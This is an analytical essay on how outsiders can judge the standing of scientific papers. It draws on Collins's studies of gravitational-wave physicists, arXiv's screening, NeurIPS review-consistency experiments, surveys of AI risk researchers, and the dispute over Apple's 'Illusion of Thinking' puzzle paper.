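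An author's record is easier to check, because anyone can look it up, and several of the physicists did. One searched for Clapham and found an acceptable university, no sign of his degrees, and nothing published in the past decade in a journal that the physicist had much confidence in. An outsider could have run the same search but would not have known which journals deserve confidence. Even an experienced physicist from another field, who read a draft of Collins's paper and tried the same search, saw "no obvious red flags".

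Clapham had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, and the latest 40, going back to May 2002, were all in a category called General Physics. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, explain that arXiv created this category in 1996 for papers by people with conventional backgrounds whose work had moved away from anything physicists cared about. Physicists knew that a listing there was a warning sign, but arXiv's site did not explain this. The explanation fits into one sentence, and an outsider who had read it could have judged Clapham's record in a minute.

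Outsiders can also count self-citations, but they have no rule for how many is too many. One respondent pointed out that Collins cites himself about as often as Clapham does. Collins explains that he has studied the same physicists since 1972 and that his own discipline treated his approach as heretical for several years, but many cranks could give the same explanation.

Collins recognised the attack on relativity as stale because he had spent so long among physicists, and he thinks less experienced readers would not. This seems too pessimistic, since popular books on relativity explain how well experiments have confirmed it, and someone who had read one would probably be wary of a paper that contradicted it. But they would first have to notice the contradiction, which is harder when the paper's main claim is about light in LIGO's tubes.

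### Fringe journals and viXra

*Progress in Physics* began publishing in 2005. Its editors printed a declaration of academic freedom that accused leading journals of censorship and of keeping a blacklist of dissenters. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) describes it as one of a small group of similar outlets. *Galilean Electrodynamics*, founded in 1989, publishes refereed papers against relativity, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang. *Apeiron*, which ran from 1987 to 2012, had an editorial board of academics. The *General Science Journal* lets authors present theories without prior assessment. The preprint server viXra, whose name is arXiv spelled backwards, held more than 10,000 papers when the 2017 paper was written. It accepts everything except what is vulgar, libellous, plagiarised or dangerously misleading. After LIGO announced its first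 detection in 2016, at least two full papers disputing it appeared on viXra.

Papers from these outlets mostly look like other physics papers, and their authors' qualifications don't help much in telling them apart. Of the 23 presenters listed for the 2014 conference of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, a society of dissident physicists, at least nine had doctorates in physics or a related subject, and a few held university posts.

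Collins and colleagues therefore tell policymakers to look at how a group behaves, and to take it less seriously if its main purpose is to oppose mainstream science. Another warning sign is a belief in individual brilliance so strong that members' work doesn't have to satisfy anyone else. One leader of the Alliance told its members that consensus was "detrimental and dangerous". An outsider can find statements like this on a society's website or in a journal's description of itself, so a little more reading helps here.

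But these criteria are much less useful for judging a single paper than for sorting groups and journals. Weber published his last claim in an ordinary, if unfashionable, journal, and he never wanted to overthrow physics. The criteria also work poorly on what the three sociologists call marshy ground, where physicists disagree about what belongs to physics. For long periods, most physicists thought the foundations of quantum theory were not a respectable subject. The sociologists cite the historian David Kaiser's claim that work in this area later proved very valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.

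### How arXiv's filter worked

Clapham's paper had too many warning signs to show whether an outsider could ever tell which papers to ignore as insiders do. To test that, Collins needed papers without such signs and a reader with no access to the insiders' gossip. He used arXiv's screening software as the reader, with help from Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv.

Collins and colleagues say the software checked each submission in two steps. It first compared the frequencies of the submission's technical words with those in papers from arXiv's existing research communities, and flagged the submission if it matched none of them. It then looked at the most common words in the language, such as "the" and "of", because Ginsparg had found that members of a scientific community use them in recognisable proportions. The software made allowances for authors whose first language was not English. Human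 moderators decided what to do with the flagged papers, and arXiv generally posted the rest without further review.

Ginsparg compared the software's flags with the moderators' final decisions from July 2014 to July 2015. arXiv received 55,667 physics submissions in that time and rejected 537 of them, just under 1%. The software could not process papers that were too short or not in English, but it had flagged 88% of the other rejected papers. It had also flagged 91% of the 302 papers that moderators moved to General Physics.

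The 88% is probably too high. If the software missed a bad paper and no moderator happened to look at it, arXiv posted the paper and recorded it as accepted, so the software's mistake wasn't counted.

Collins and colleagues also do not report how many good papers the software flagged. If it flagged 5% of the 55,130 papers that arXiv did not reject, it would have raised about 2,760 false alarms against roughly 470 correct flags, and only about one flagged paper in seven would have deserved rejection. The true rate may be much lower, but without it we can't judge how significant it is that the software would have flagged Clapham.

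### Four papers that passed

The test required competent papers that specialists did not take seriously. No search could find them because, according to the theory being tested, only an insider can recognise such papers. So Collins chose two from gravitational-wave physics, and Reyes-Galindo chose two from subjects he had worked on as a physicist.

Collins picked Weber's last paper and the 1989 supernova paper. The software passed Weber's last paper. It would have sent the supernova paper to a moderator, but only so the moderator could decide whether it belonged under instruments or high-energy physics.

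One of Reyes-Galindo's choices was the 1978 acoustics paper that a referee had asked him to stop citing. Collins and colleagues report that arXiv would have accepted it automatically as a normal paper. The other was a 2015 paper by Vladimir Mostepanenko, a respected theorist of the Casimir effect, a tiny force between surfaces that are very close together. In the early 2000s he and his collaborators claimed they could compare theory and experiment very precisely. The claim depended on which of two models of a metal surface one used, and other groups resisted it for a decade. Nobody won, and younger physicists moved on to other questions. Mostepanenko's 2015 paper went over the old arguments again. A specialist the team consulted said that insiders would look at such papers and think "oh no, not this again!", but he also said they were technically correct. arXiv had already posted Mostepanenko's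 paper in its quantum physics section.

The software flagged none of the four papers as fringe. Collins and his co-authors regard it as a generous stand-in for a non-expert, so they conclude that an outsider would be unlikely to spot them either. It is generous in one respect, because no human reader could compare a paper's wording with half a million others. But it is otherwise a very poor stand-in, since it can't follow an argument, check a number or look for a reply. A careful reader of the supernova paper would have questioned the figure of 2,400 solar masses, which a program that counts words can't do.

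The choice of papers also limits the result. Collins and Reyes-Galindo picked papers that looked competent, so we would expect those papers to pass a test of looking competent. The exercise shows that such papers exist but not how common they are, which is more useful for a reporter or an official to know. If one published paper in ten thousand is like this, a careful reader will almost never find one by accident, though a campaigner might still give her many of them.

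Two of the four are also doubtful examples. The only evidence against the acoustics paper is one referee's remark. Collins and colleagues mention in a footnote that Mostepanenko's work still had a high reputation among one group of physicists, so the 2015 paper's standing depended on whom one asked. The other two examples are solid, but both involve Weber.

### Citation counts

Collins and colleagues then checked whether citation counts could separate discredited papers from sound ones, which the software could not do. By August 2015 Google Scholar listed 93 citations for the acoustics paper, which had accumulated steadily since 1978. The supernova paper had 67, fewer than ten of them from the last five years, and Weber's last paper had eight. Mostepanenko's paper was only months old and had five, including two by himself and one that was highly critical. Wakefield's retracted paper had over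 two thousand, so no cut-off would separate the two groups.

A citation count of zero is also hard to interpret, because citation habits differ between fields. Collins and colleagues quote research that found about 20% of papers in medicine, 40% in science and engineering and 95% in the humanities were still uncited five years after publication. Even within high-energy physics, 11% of theoretical papers had no citations from other authors, compared with 6% of experimental papers.

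A lack of citations is a stronger sign that experts distrust a paper when its claim is sensational. In 2008 three physicists posted a paper on arXiv that reanalysed the supernova data and strengthened the original claim. It would have been major news if other physicists had believed it, but by 2015 it had one citation, in a footnote to a doctoral thesis. An outsider who distrusted older papers with sensational claims and hardly any citations would have been right about this one and about Weber's last. The rule would not have helped with the acoustics paper, which claimed nothing sensational, and it is useless for a new preprint, which has had no time to be cited.

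### A sociologist among the physicists

Collins proposes immersion instead, and he has tested it on himself. In the first test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them by email. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked him as the physicist, as he recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017). According to the news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he believed that peer reviewers and science journalists could reach the same level without formal study.

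The physicist Chad Orzel was less impressed, and in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (2006) he described the questions as qualitative. Such questions suited Collins, who has never claimed that he could do the calculations. They were still a fair test of whether he could talk like a member of the field, but seven questions and one opponent are weak evidence for anything more.

About ten years later, the same physicist set eight new questions for the second test. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change with ten times the laser power. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups marked the 72 answers in random order, giving each between one and four points, so each respondent's highest possible total was 32.

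| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above physicists in other specialties. This is good evidence that a person can learn a field's technical talk without doing its work, and that a general training in physics does not supply it. Two social scientists who did not know Collins's work also marked the answers. They gave everybody between 17 and 20, so they could not tell a specialist's answer from a guess by someone in their own discipline. This is the closest this research comes to an experiment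 on lay readers, though it had only two.

Collins also asked two physicists at another university to mark the answers. One gave everybody about the same mark. The other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, the only wide gap any marker gave. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether his style had revealed who he was. This outsider may have noticed something that four insiders had missed, or just been lucky.

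Collins marked less accurately because some of his knowledge was out of date. On a question about underground detectors, he thought the physicists were wrong because he remembered that the main reason to build underground was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind and weather. In the decade since he had been close to the field, physicists had decided that ripples in the ground mattered far more. He takes this as an example of what happens when someone loses contact with a field. But he also quotes a 2011 review article that states the newer view plainly, so on this point someone who had only read the literature would have done better than he did.

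These tests measure technical talk, and there is less evidence on whether outsiders can tell which papers a field ignores. Before he sent out Clapham's paper, Collins, who has no physics degree, guessed that the physicists would ignore it as they had ignored Weber's last one, and he was right about all ten. But this was not hard to predict, since Clapham was arguing that the whole field was wasting its time.

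Collins's own account of the second test suggests that a person can have one ability without the other. He thought he could fill the gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails or phone calls, but learning people's competence and biases takes years, and he had been away too long. When LIGO picked up its first signal in September 2015, he kept 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He told one of the physicists that a certain argument seemed very weird, and the physicist agreed but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so the remark meant nothing to him.

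## Does AI research have a shared sense of which results count?

All ten physicists who answered Collins about Clapham's paper meant to ignore it. Their field was so small that Collins had once known most of the people in it. Machine learning, the part of AI research that trains systems on data, is much bigger. One of its main conferences, NeurIPS, received 21,575 papers in 2025 and used 20,518 reviewers, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The chairs admitted that even experienced reviewers may struggle with some topics because the expert communities are "still emerging". On such topics, there may be no settled opinion for an outsider to learn.

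Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other sciences. Acceptance decisions are therefore a convenient measure of agreement, and NeurIPS has twice asked two committees to judge the same papers.

### Two committees, same papers

In 2014 the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers randomly into two groups and split the area chairs, the senior researchers who turn reviews into decisions, by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each group then judged the chosen papers independently.

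Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Researchers were startled that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, warn that this figure rests on only about 40 acceptances per committee. The true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

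*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee was judging the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and again each rejected about half of what the other accepted. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which were counted as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 27%.

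The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's marks of distinction, and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A spotlight therefore mostly reflects one committee's taste, though a reporter might take it for the judgment of the whole field.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements, and NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* instead tests whether language models can help reviewers. Huang estimated the disagreement from public review scores at ICLR, another large conference, for 2017 to 2025, and got 20–25% with no clear trend. The same method gave 22% for NeurIPS 2021, where the real committees had disagreed on 27%, so the ICLR figures are probably too low.

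Individual reviewers agree even less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which drew on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, reports that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the scores measure

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

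score = quality that all the reviewers see + this reviewer's general generosity + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the scores were corrected for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

Seven years after the conference, they counted the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones.

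The first half of that conclusion is generous, because a correlation of 0.22 means that scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations. The result for accepted papers is less damning than it looks, because nearly all of them had high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect across such a narrow range. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

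Even people who know the papers well often disagree about which are better. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time. Only about a third of the requested rankings came in, so the sample may be unusual, but careless reading is unlikely to explain the co-authors' disagreement.

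Authors seem to know something that reviewers miss. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues collected similar rankings at ICML, a third large conference, in 2023. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked first gained 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Review scores predicted citations less well. The most-cited paper had 979 citations, and its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers gave it a lower score than the same authors' other submissions. ICML decided to collect rankings again in 2026 to help identify poor reviews.

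This fits Collins's view that people close to research know things about it that the text does not convey. But authors may also have promoted their favourites harder. Su and colleagues accounted for self-citation and for how early a preprint appeared, but not for every kind of promotion.

### Why committees can disagree and still distrust the same papers

Deciding which papers to accept at a conference is different from deciding which to believe. Imagine two committees that each choose 25 of the same 100 papers. Both consider the same ten outstanding and the same ten untrustworthy, and they fill their remaining 15 places by drawing lots among the other 80. On average, about three of those 80 papers will be drawn by both committees (15 × 15 ÷ 80 = 2.8). Even though the committees agree completely about which ten papers to distrust, they will share about 13 of their 25 acceptances and disagree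 on about 24 papers, which is close to the level of disagreement at NeurIPS.

If both committees distrust 40 papers and admire eight, the result is much the same. They share about 14 acceptances and disagree on 23 papers. So we can't tell from the NeurIPS results whether everybody distrusts many of the same papers or only a few.

The papers that both committees turned down in 2021 are weak evidence of a shared sense of which results count. There were 580 of them, counting withdrawals as rejections, but most submissions fail, and two committees choosing at random would both have turned down about 527. Rejection is also a poor sign of distrust, since Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other conferences or journals.

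The handling of disputed papers is better evidence. When only one committee wanted a paper, the 2021 conference accepted it unless it had a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs rejected four of the 203 disputed papers on these grounds, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So the committees mostly disagreed about how much a sound paper was worth.

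The chairs also asked the area chairs what had happened and got answers about 99 of the disputed papers. In nearly half the answers, the area chairs described the paper as borderline. In some other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Those cases were failures of checking and do not suggest that the two committees had different views about incorrect proofs.

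### Which faults are written down?

Machine learning researchers have some stock reasons for doubting a result. One is a weak baseline, where a new method looks good because its authors compared it with an old or badly adjusted one. Another is leakage, where the training data included the test questions. Researchers are also wary of claims that rest on a single benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or come without code.

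An outsider can see at once when a paper has no code. She can also count its benchmarks, but she may not know whether researchers still respect them. To recognise a weak baseline, she has to know which rival methods are currently strong, which she can usually learn from other recent papers. Leakage is harder to detect. An insider knows to ask about it, but she can't check for it either if the authors don't describe the training data.

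Some of these expectations are now written in a checklist that anyone can read in a few minutes. In 2021 NeurIPS began asking authors to complete it, and Beygelzimer and colleagues reprint it with their own answers. Its questions include whether the authors have described their work's limitations, released code and data, explained how they split the data and chose the training settings, and reported error bars. But no question directly covers whether rival methods were tested fairly, whether the test material was in the model's training data, or whether one benchmark was enough.

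An outsider also can't learn from a written rule when insiders will excuse a breach. Beygelzimer and colleagues answered "No" to the question about code and data because the data would have identified authors and reviewers. A reader who dismissed every paper with that answer would discard the best available evidence on peer review in machine learning.

Conferences keep adding to the written rules. ICML warned authors in 2026 about "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Authors must now treat all their own submissions as prior work, and cite and discuss related ones in each paper.

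Researchers do not agree about other faults, such as references invented by a language model. The NeurIPS board took the view that these do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, replies that papers with such references are as much of a problem as papers with invented experimental results. Some researchers would therefore support an outsider who dismissed a paper for this fault, but the NeurIPS board would disagree with her.

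### Standards that change with the topic

Machine learning papers with the same review score can have different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the conference accepted 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics was much smaller, at about six percentage points for that score in 2026.

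The gaps may be fair, because reviewers on one topic may score papers more generously than reviewers on another, and area chairs may know this and adjust. If so, a newcomer has to learn each topic's scoring habits separately.

Acceptance rates also shift quickly. The rate for papers on graph and geometry learning, which deals with data structured as networks and shapes, was about five percentage points above the conference average in 2024 and about six points below it in 2026. Xu and colleagues can't say whether the papers got worse or reviewers lost interest. Either way, an outsider who learned in 2024 how the conference treated this work would have been out of date by 2026.

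### Four communities that judge work on AI risk

Several kinds of experts read papers on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Academic machine learning researchers may review such a paper for a conference. Staff at AI laboratories may want to know whether it applies to the models they are building. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, may discuss it on a forum. Researchers on present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, may think its question is the wrong one to study. Some people belong to more than one group.

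Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, borrows Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI safety. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems, while those who take the philosophy approach reason about very advanced future systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible with today's. A paper that takes the philosophy approach could easily have high standing among alignment researchers and none among engineers.

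Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew some ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 30% |
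| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things on the way, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model by reducing its average error on example data | 43% | 26% |
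| Markov random fields | A way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

The academics knew much less about instrumental convergence than an alignment researcher might expect. But more of them were familiar with the alignment problem than with Markov random fields, which machine learning textbooks cover. So some of this unfamiliarity would exist between any two branches of a large subject.

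In the abstract of the survey, Field writes that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it or had at least heard of it. A journalist who repeated the abstract's claim would repeat Field's content error.

The groups also disagreed about whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27, industry respondents 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers' average comes from very few people, since all the averages Field gives for them are what we would get from a group of seven. Most of them came through a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Still, across all groups, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic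 risks.

Field suggests that some experts dismiss these risks because they do not know the literature. People who knew about instrumental convergence were a little less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have come before their reading.

Field also gave each respondent one of four passages at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed. One short passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. One respondent read the argument and rejected the kind of evidence it used, complaining that "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

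The survey shows less about the other two communities. Field put all industry engineers and researchers in one category, which does not separate laboratory staff from other company employees who work with AI. Researchers on present harms had no category, and no question tested knowledge of their ideas. Their concerns appear only in written comments, such as one that named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing risk. The answers date from early 2025 or before, and experts' opinions may have changed since.

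The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides a little evidence on ethics. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, for example because of bias or threats to privacy. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. Most reviewers had not picked up whatever judgement specialists on present harms may share.

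### Immersion in one camp

Immersion worked for Collins because gravitational-wave physicists largely agreed, so it did not matter much whom he talked to. A reporter who spent two years among alignment researchers would learn to treat instrumental convergence as a basic idea. A colleague who spent two years among academics at NeurIPS would find that most of them hardly knew the term. Both reporters would have gained real interactional expertise. But if either wrote that "AI researchers" accept or ignore the idea, she would be mistaking one camp's view for the whole field's, a standing error that immersion had helped to cause.

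Collins could reply that each camp is its own field and that his theory applies within each. This is reasonable, and the disputed reputation of Mostepanenko's work suggests that physics has such camps too. But a minister deciding whether to act on a warning about AI would first have to choose a camp, just as the Bendectin judges first had to choose among specialties. A reviewer in *American Scientist* complained that *Rethinking Expertise* does not tell a juror or an official which experts to trust, or how much interactional expertise would be enough.

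The camps probably agree more about what makes a result faulty than about which questions matter. All of them would probably reject an incorrect proof, or a high test score from a model trained on the answers. An outsider can use what she learns about spotting such faults whichever camp teaches her, but what she learns about which risks are serious will depend much more on the camp.

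## How are AI preprints misread outside the field?

Outsiders usually meet an AI paper as a preprint on arXiv, before a conference committee has read it, and there are now far more preprints than anyone can read. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. A Polish news report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, gives 26,646 for September 2025. September submissions therefore grew by about 30% in one year and 51% in the next.

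Those figures cover every subject. The Russian-language news site The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, while other sections doubled. Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, applied the sixfold figure to all of computer science, a small content error that a reader could catch with a calculator. If computer science made up even a third of the 2024 figure of 20,569 submissions, a sixfold rise would bring it to about 41,000, which is more than arXiv received altogether.

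### What arXiv checks

arXiv's moderators still screen papers without refereeing them, but since October 2025 arXiv has tightened its rules several times, mostly because language models have made papers so easy to write.

The first change affected review articles and position papers in computer science. Under the rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv will consider these papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. 404 Media introduced its story by saying that arXiv would "no longer accept" them, which leaves out this exception. A newly posted position paper in computer science has therefore passed peer review, even though it may be pure argument, while the experimental paper listed next to it may not have. Most people would expect the experimental paper to be the reviewed one.

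In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting a university email address alone as enough for a first submission. Jones (2026) reports that a newcomer now needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. The endorser vouches for the person as a member of the research community, not for the paper. Physics Today (2026) explains that in February arXiv began requiring an English version of every paper, partly because of what moderators can judge.

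In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. It will act on evidence such as invented references or a chatbot's instructions left in the text (ETV Bharat, 2026). A moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the year, the author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence must be "incontrovertible", so the ban won't catch authors who remove such evidence from a poor paper.

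The latest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls it a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but The Insider reports that a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it. Five colleagues who took turns uploading could therefore still submit ten papers a month.

These rules don't show what specialists think of a paper, and they would not stop a well-written paper with doubtful data, such as the MIT preprint on materials science that arXiv later withdrew. The large number of new papers also makes filtering harder for specialists, who used to rely on their reading habits. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without help from AI tools.

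### Does the reader know it is a preprint?

The best-known counts of how journalists describe preprints come from coverage of COVID-19, not AI. Alice Fleerackers and colleagues studied more than 450 news stories from 15 outlets that mentioned any of 100 COVID-19 preprints posted between January and April 2020. A little over half of the stories described the work at least once as a preprint, preliminary or unreviewed, according to The Journalist's Resource. Fleerackers told her university's news service, SFU (2021), that even the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* did not consistently label preprints this way.

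Times Higher Education's *Journalists ‘gloss over’ preprints’ unreliability* cites earlier research on health preprints in which only one story in five mentioned that the work had not been peer reviewed. During the pandemic, *Wired* and two medical websites were the most likely to include a warning, and *The Conversation*, where academics write for the public, was among the least likely. Fleerackers suggested that its writers may have thought their readers already understood how science works. But outlets with less expert readers often republish its articles, and the missing warning could mislead those readers.

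A "not yet peer-reviewed" warning is less useful in AI. Many of the field's most important results first appear as preprints or company reports, and some never go to a journal, so the warning applies to good and bad work alike. Peer review wouldn't reliably separate the two either, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed. The label corrects a content error, because the reader learns what kind of document she has, but she still doesn't know its standing.

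Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of preprints in AI policy documents. The evidence on policy comes from individual cases, including the one on biology below.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They gave these models four kinds of puzzle and made each puzzle gradually bigger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size and used a program to check every move.

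On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time, and the reasoning models began to write less working as the puzzles approached that size. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, made little difference.

Many people outside the field took Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" as a verdict on whether AI can reason at all. The researchers partly invited this reading by writing that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". But they also wrote that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Anyone who reported that Apple had shown reasoning models cannot reason misreported its findings, because the paper states the limits of the experiment. VentureBeat's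 writers were more careful, saying that they were not machine learning researchers, that they were not prepared to call Apple wrong, and that the dispute was far from settled.

Insiders also knew that the Apple paper continued a long argument. Researchers had been publishing failures of language models for years, and newer models had often overcome them. After only skimming the paper, the software developer Simon Willison described it in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025) as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose language models' failings. An outsider could have found part of this history in Apple's reference list, which includes the 2022 paper *Large language models still can't plan* and a follow-up on reasoning models. But a list of titles doesn't show how other researchers regard that kind of work or how well its conclusions have lasted.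 A reporter who treated the Apple paper as a bombshell was therefore also making an error about its standing.

### A reply that began as a joke

Within days, a rebuttal titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared on arXiv. Its first author was "C. Opus" of Anthropic, the language model Claude Opus, and its second was Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the revised version, Lawsen (2025) explains that he removed Claude's name because arXiv does not allow AI authors, and thanks Claude for most of the writing.

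The best-known objection in the reply was that the models had run out of room to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Apple let the models write up to 64,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models process. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Fewest moves (2^N − 1) | Tokens needed for the list of moves |
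|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

At 13 disks the list of moves no longer fits within the limit, and Lawsen was right that no model could pass there. But the models were already failing at about eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of the limit. In an earlier version of the reply, he and Claude had assumed that a model would write out its whole list of moves again at every step. Under that assumption, a model could solve at most six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models did not work this way, and Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix.

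He then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answered this well in their revised version. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth of 255. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move partway through it.

The sudden collapse may still have a simple explanation, because a small, constant error rate would also look like a collapse on a graph. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a slip, its chance of a perfect answer is about 73% with five disks (0.999 to the power 310) and about 8% with eight (0.999 to the power 2,550). The Apple researchers tested a related idea by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still failed at eight disks. This doesn't rule out ordinary slips,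 because a model can be wrong without being random. Their better evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

The reply's objection to another puzzle was correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For larger groups, Apple used a boat that holds three, which mathematicians had already shown can't get more than five pairs across. Apple's first version included groups of six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. Even RCR Wireless (2025), in an article defending Apple's approach, called this a weak point, since a model that correctly answered "no solution" would have been marked wrong.

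Shojaee and colleagues dropped those groups, along with towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so their main finding still held. But their response to critics says only that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle and makes it "less suitable". They do not say outright that they had graded models on impossible puzzles, and someone who reads only the revised paper could easily miss this.

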